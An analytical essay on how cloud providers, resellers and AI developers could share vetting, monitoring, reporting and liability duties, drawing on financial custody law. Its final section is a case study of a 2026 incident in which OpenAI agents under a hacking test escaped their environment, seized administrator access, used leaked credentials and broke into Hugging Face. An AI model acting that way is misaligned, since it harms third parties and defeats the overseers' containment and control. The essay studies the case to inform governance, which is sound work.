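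Some providers could lose more than a customer's rent by reporting that customer. Amazon and Google own large parts of Anthropic, and Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute* describes how Google and the chip designer Broadcom also bear some of the risk that Anthropic will not make its long-term payments. If Google reported Anthropic and the report led to a shutdown, Google could lose rent, the value of its shares and money on the payments it backs. The Vanderbilt article cites a finding by the Federal Trade Commission, the US competition and consumer agency, that when chips were scarce, large cloud companies gave firms they had invested in priority over smaller start-ups. That finding is about commercial favours, but it makes it less safe to assume that providers would vet all customers equally.

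Developers that own their data centres have no outside host. Egan and Heim suggest that their scheme might extend to in-house compute above a threshold, but a Google data-centre manager reporting on Google DeepMind would be reporting on his own employer. European fund law avoids this conflict of interest by forbidding a fund's manager to act as its depositary. Madoff's firm had custody of the assets it claimed to manage, which helped him hide his fraud. A rule that applied only to cloud providers would not cover in-house developers, which would need an outside auditor to do the depositary's job.

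### Dividing the duties along one chain

Suppose a property company in Finland owns a data centre and leases it to a cloud provider, which installs 20,000 chips. The provider rents all of them to a reseller, and the reseller rents them to a Swiss start-up that trains a model for five months. Of the four companies, only the start-up knows what the model is for.

*From Compute to Coercion*, a paper on AI-enabled influence and cyber operations, offers criteria for assigning responsibilities. A provider's duties would scale with the severity and likelihood of the harm and with the provider's knowledge, control, available means and leverage over the customer. The paper examines how governments could meet their own obligations by regulating providers. It does not claim that providers already owe a general duty of this kind under international law.

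The table below applies those criteria and custody's rules on delegation to the Finnish chain. It is analysis, not a description of current law or of any author's proposal. Strict liability means a firm has to pay even if it was careful.

| Duty | Data-centre owner | Cloud provider | Reseller | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | Lease only to a provider that vets its customers | Check the reseller's vetting before signing, and leave if it stops being adequate | Refuse customers it cannot identify | Choose hosts and contractors with adequate security |
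| Identification | The provider | The reseller and its owners; for frontier-sized orders, the developer as well | The developer and its owners | Disclose its owners and anyone for whom it is training the model |
| Monitoring | Power use and access to the building | Number of chips, rate of use, type of very large jobs | Payments, changes of owner, subletting | The data, the safety tests and what the model does |
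| Reporting | Unexplained equipment or power use, to the provider | Runs above a threshold and unresolved suspicions, to an authority | Answers to the provider; suspicions, to an authority | Purpose, test results and serious incidents, to an authority |
| Liability for its own conduct | Careless choice of tenant | Careless vetting; missing or false reports | The same, and false answers to the provider | Harm from its own conduct in building, testing or releasing the model |
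| Strict liability for a delegate | No | Yes for missing identity records and erased customer data; no for harm the model causes | The same, if it uses another reseller | Yes for contractors that run or test the model for it |

The provider has the most to do because it has both information and leverage. It can count the chips and cut off access to them, and the reseller depends on it for supply. The property company can read the electricity meter, but it has no contract with the reseller or the start-up and may not know that either exists.

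For ordinary orders, the provider would follow the correspondent-banking rule and vet only the reseller. The table makes an exception for frontier-sized orders, for which the provider would also identify the developer. This is practical because such orders are rare. A reseller with 600 small clients can reasonably keep their names private, but one that supplies 20,000 chips to a single client can name that client with little difficulty. The reseller may fear that the provider will use the name to steal its client, so the contract should allow only compliance staff to see it.

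### When should a provider pay for a reseller's mistake?

A European depositary is liable for losses caused by its subcustodian. This works because the losses can be counted and the depositary can inspect or replace the subcustodian. Some failures by resellers of cloud compute meet the same conditions.

For example, if the provider relies on the reseller to identify the start-up and the identity records turn out not to exist, a regulator could charge the provider a fixed penalty without proving carelessness. The provider could have asked to see the records on the first day. It could also recover the penalty from the reseller by contract, as a depositary may recover from a subcustodian.

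The same reasoning applies if the reseller erases the partly trained model and every backup. After 90 days, the rent needed to repeat the work would be:

20,000 chips × 2,160 hours × $2 ≈ $86 million

That is a large sum, but the provider could insure against it or cap it in the contract. Theft is less straightforward, because the start-up would still have its own copy of the model. Its loss would depend on what the thief did with the stolen copy, and much of the harm might fall on other people.

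Strict liability for what the finished model does would go much further. Its supporters could argue that a provider facing the full cost of a disaster would vet customers as carefully as the risk deserved, and that its insurer would insist on it, but this requires someone to be able to estimate the risk. Suppose the provider expects $28 million in profit from the contract and a disaster would cost $10 billion. If one such customer in a thousand causes a disaster, the expected cost is $10 million and the contract is still worth having, but at one in a hundred it is $100 million and the provider should refuse. Nobody has the data to choose between those rates, and the provider cannot improve its estimate by reading the customer's files.

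A depositary can defend itself by showing that an external event caused the loss. For cloud providers, that defence might also cover nearly every case, because the customer or a later user chooses how to use the model. Courts would then spend years deciding what the provider could have controlled.

A working paper summarised on Oxford Law Blogs (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about companies that help businesses validate their compliance with AI rules. It starts from theories about financial gatekeepers, but finds that these companies differ too much from gatekeepers for strict liability, and recommends rules on transparency and governance instead. It does not discuss cloud providers, which know even less about a model than these companies do.

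### Five positions on what providers should do

Nobody in the compute-governance literature makes a full case for leaving providers alone. Commenters who told the Department of Commerce that identity rules would not work come closest. A better argument would add that vetting has a weak record in finance. Providers can already enforce their contracts, investigators can get warrants for their records, and sanctions and export law cover some of the most worrying customers. Microsoft acted against Unit 8200 without any new duty, but only after journalists reported on the unit's use of its services, and a start-up training a model in secret may never attract such reporting. Leaving the law as it is makes most sense if large training runs are seldom dangerous, or if rules would push the dangerous ones to other countries.

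Requiring only identity checks would add the least to providers' duties. President Trump's 2021 order on foreign cloud customers, which remains in force, supports this approach, and so would the Department of Commerce's proposed 2024 rule if it were adopted without its AI reporting requirement. Identity checks don't require providers to inspect customers' files, and most other duties depend on knowing who the customer is. But the checks are most useful to investigators after an attack, because a correctly identified customer could still train any model it liked.

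Egan and Heim would also require providers to report certain customers above a compute threshold to the government, and the Department's 2024 proposal would have required similar reports on foreign customers. These reports would give officials information that doesn't come from the developer, using records that providers already keep. The plan needs an authority that can interpret the reports and act on them within a few weeks, and the threshold misses small, specialised models.

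A fourth group would have providers verify what type of job is running. Heim and colleagues are the main advocates, and newer experiments on disguised training make their idea look more practical than it did in 2024. A provider might detect, without opening a file, that a customer who claims to be serving a chatbot is actually training a large model. Heim and colleagues add that privacy law is a smaller obstacle than it might seem, because rules such as Europe's General Data Protection Regulation mainly protect individuals, and the customers here are companies. But detecting a false claim matters only if customers have to declare their use, and correctly identifying the type of job still doesn't reveal its purpose.

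The European Union and California have put most of their new duties on developers rather than cloud providers. A developer can answer questions that a provider could only pass on, and it can change the model. Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, argues that law should also build the institutions that produce and apply rules, and gives registration of frontier models as an example. A secretive developer might not register, but a provider could ask for a registration number before renting out 20,000 chips. The provider could check the number without having to judge the model. Heim and colleagues also intend their scheme to complement rules for developers.

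Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, go beyond all five. They want governments to be able to stop any training run above a set size, using a global register of chips, licences, limits built into the hardware and KYC checks. They compare the preventive parts to payroll tax, which an employer withholds before the worker is paid. Some of the regulatory proposals they discuss set a first ceiling at 10²⁵ FLOP. At 40% utilisation, the customer with 20,000 H100s would reach it in about two weeks:

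10²⁵ ÷ (20,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4) = 1.25 × 10⁶ seconds ≈ 14.5 days

The same ceiling would apply to a cancer researcher and a weapons designer, so providers would not need to know the purpose of a training run. Al Ramiah and colleagues accept that neither the political will nor all of the technology exists yet. The plan appeals mainly to people who think that very large models are dangerous whatever their developers intend.

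### The Hugging Face incident as a test

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The models were running as agents, which can use software tools and take many steps without a person directing each one. The test measured hacking ability, and the agents were looking for ways to pass it. Identity checks could not have helped here, because any cloud provider would already know who OpenAI is.

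OpenAI has published little about whose machines the agents were using. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the test environments as "isolated virtual computers in the cloud". OpenAI's longer technical report mentions a "public cloud environment" but does not name the host or describe what the host could see. Any judgment about what the host should have noticed is therefore partly guesswork.

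From a report based on a training threshold, the government would have learned only that OpenAI was training large models, which it already knew. Workload classification would not have helped either, because the break-in happened while the models were running rather than training, and a correct label of "inference" would have raised no alarm. If its host had asked about purpose, OpenAI could have truthfully said that it was testing how well its models could hack.

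Monitoring might have helped, but the first useful signals were inside OpenAI's own systems. According to the technical report by OpenAI, the main events were:

- In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and getting internet access that it was not supposed to have.
- On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious scanning of the internal network. On-call staff traced it to the hacking test and advised that they did not need to stop the test.
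- On 5 July, responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of an internal software server. OpenAI took the server offline and made repairs.
- On 7 July, the hacking tests resumed.
- From 11 to 13 July, agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems.
- On 19 July, a new alert led OpenAI to investigate. It connected the activity to Hugging Face and told the company the next day.

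Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also reports that the agents gained administrator-level access to part of OpenAI's cloud infrastructure. On 19 July they used credentials they had found there to open new network entry points in the public cloud environment. To OpenAI's host, the requests would probably have looked like valid instructions from its customer. Even under a custodian's standard for checking orders, it would be hard to blame a host for accepting credentials that had leaked inside the customer's own systems.

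If the host had questioned OpenAI in late June, it might have received the same answer that OpenAI's on-call staff had already reached. A contract could instead require unexplained alerts to go to a senior person at the customer. OpenAI says the leaders who handled the incident on 5 July did not realize the message board was significant, although another team had seen agents using it in May. JPMorgan similarly had trouble passing on its London staff's suspicions about Madoff.

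The agents used an application hosted by a second cloud company, Modal, as a base for their attack on Hugging Face. Modal's *A note on the Hugging Face agent incident* explains that a customer owned the application, had left it open to the internet without a login, and had designed it to run code that anyone submitted. Modal says the agents did not compromise its platform and that applications are never open in this way unless the customer chooses it.

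KYC checks would have identified Modal's customer, but not whoever was sending code to the customer's application. Under the banking rule for payable-through accounts, Modal's customer would be responsible for identifying those people. Requiring a login for applications that run strangers' code would have been simpler and might have removed this route, though the agents could have found another. The amount of compute was presumably far below any threshold in the proposals for frontier AI.

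A duty on OpenAI to report incidents would have been the most likely to bring in someone from outside before the breach. If OpenAI had been required to notify an authority within 72 hours of finding that agents had escaped their limits, its report on the 5 July discovery would have been due by 8 July, three days before the agents broke into Hugging Face. If the 27 June alert had counted as such a finding, the report would have been due by 30 June. An official would still have had to understand the report and persuade OpenAI to keep the tests switched off.

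European law already requires developers of the most capable models to report incidents, but the scope of this duty is uncertain. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* notes that OpenAI did not report a separate incident in May 2026 and suggests that this uncertainty may be part of the reason. Reporting that depends on how a developer reads a definition is least reliable in unusual cases like this one.

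A central authority could also have compared the two companies' evidence, and might have connected the Hugging Face breach to OpenAI sooner. Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI contacted it the next day only to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected. When the companies shared their findings on 20 July, Hugging Face said that the name of an OpenAI server had appeared in its investigation. An earlier connection would have come too late to help Hugging Face, but it might have helped protect OpenAI's research cluster, where agents gained full control on 19 July.

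OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring, which reads the reasoning that models write out as they work, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. The true margin could be smaller, because OpenAI made the estimate with hindsight. A cloud provider would have to read its customer's data to do this kind of monitoring. It could cut off machines without reading the data, but OpenAI's own shutdown shows how hard it is to cut off only the right ones. OpenAI reported that all work with the main model's family had stopped by 23 July, then found another version still running on 29 July.

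Outsiders have examined only part of this record. OpenAI asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to analyse the agents' behaviour, but Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI limited them to events between 7 and 13 July. The decisions to let the tests continue in June and restart them in July fall outside that period or at its edge. A regulator with a right to the records could have begun its review with the alert on 27 June.
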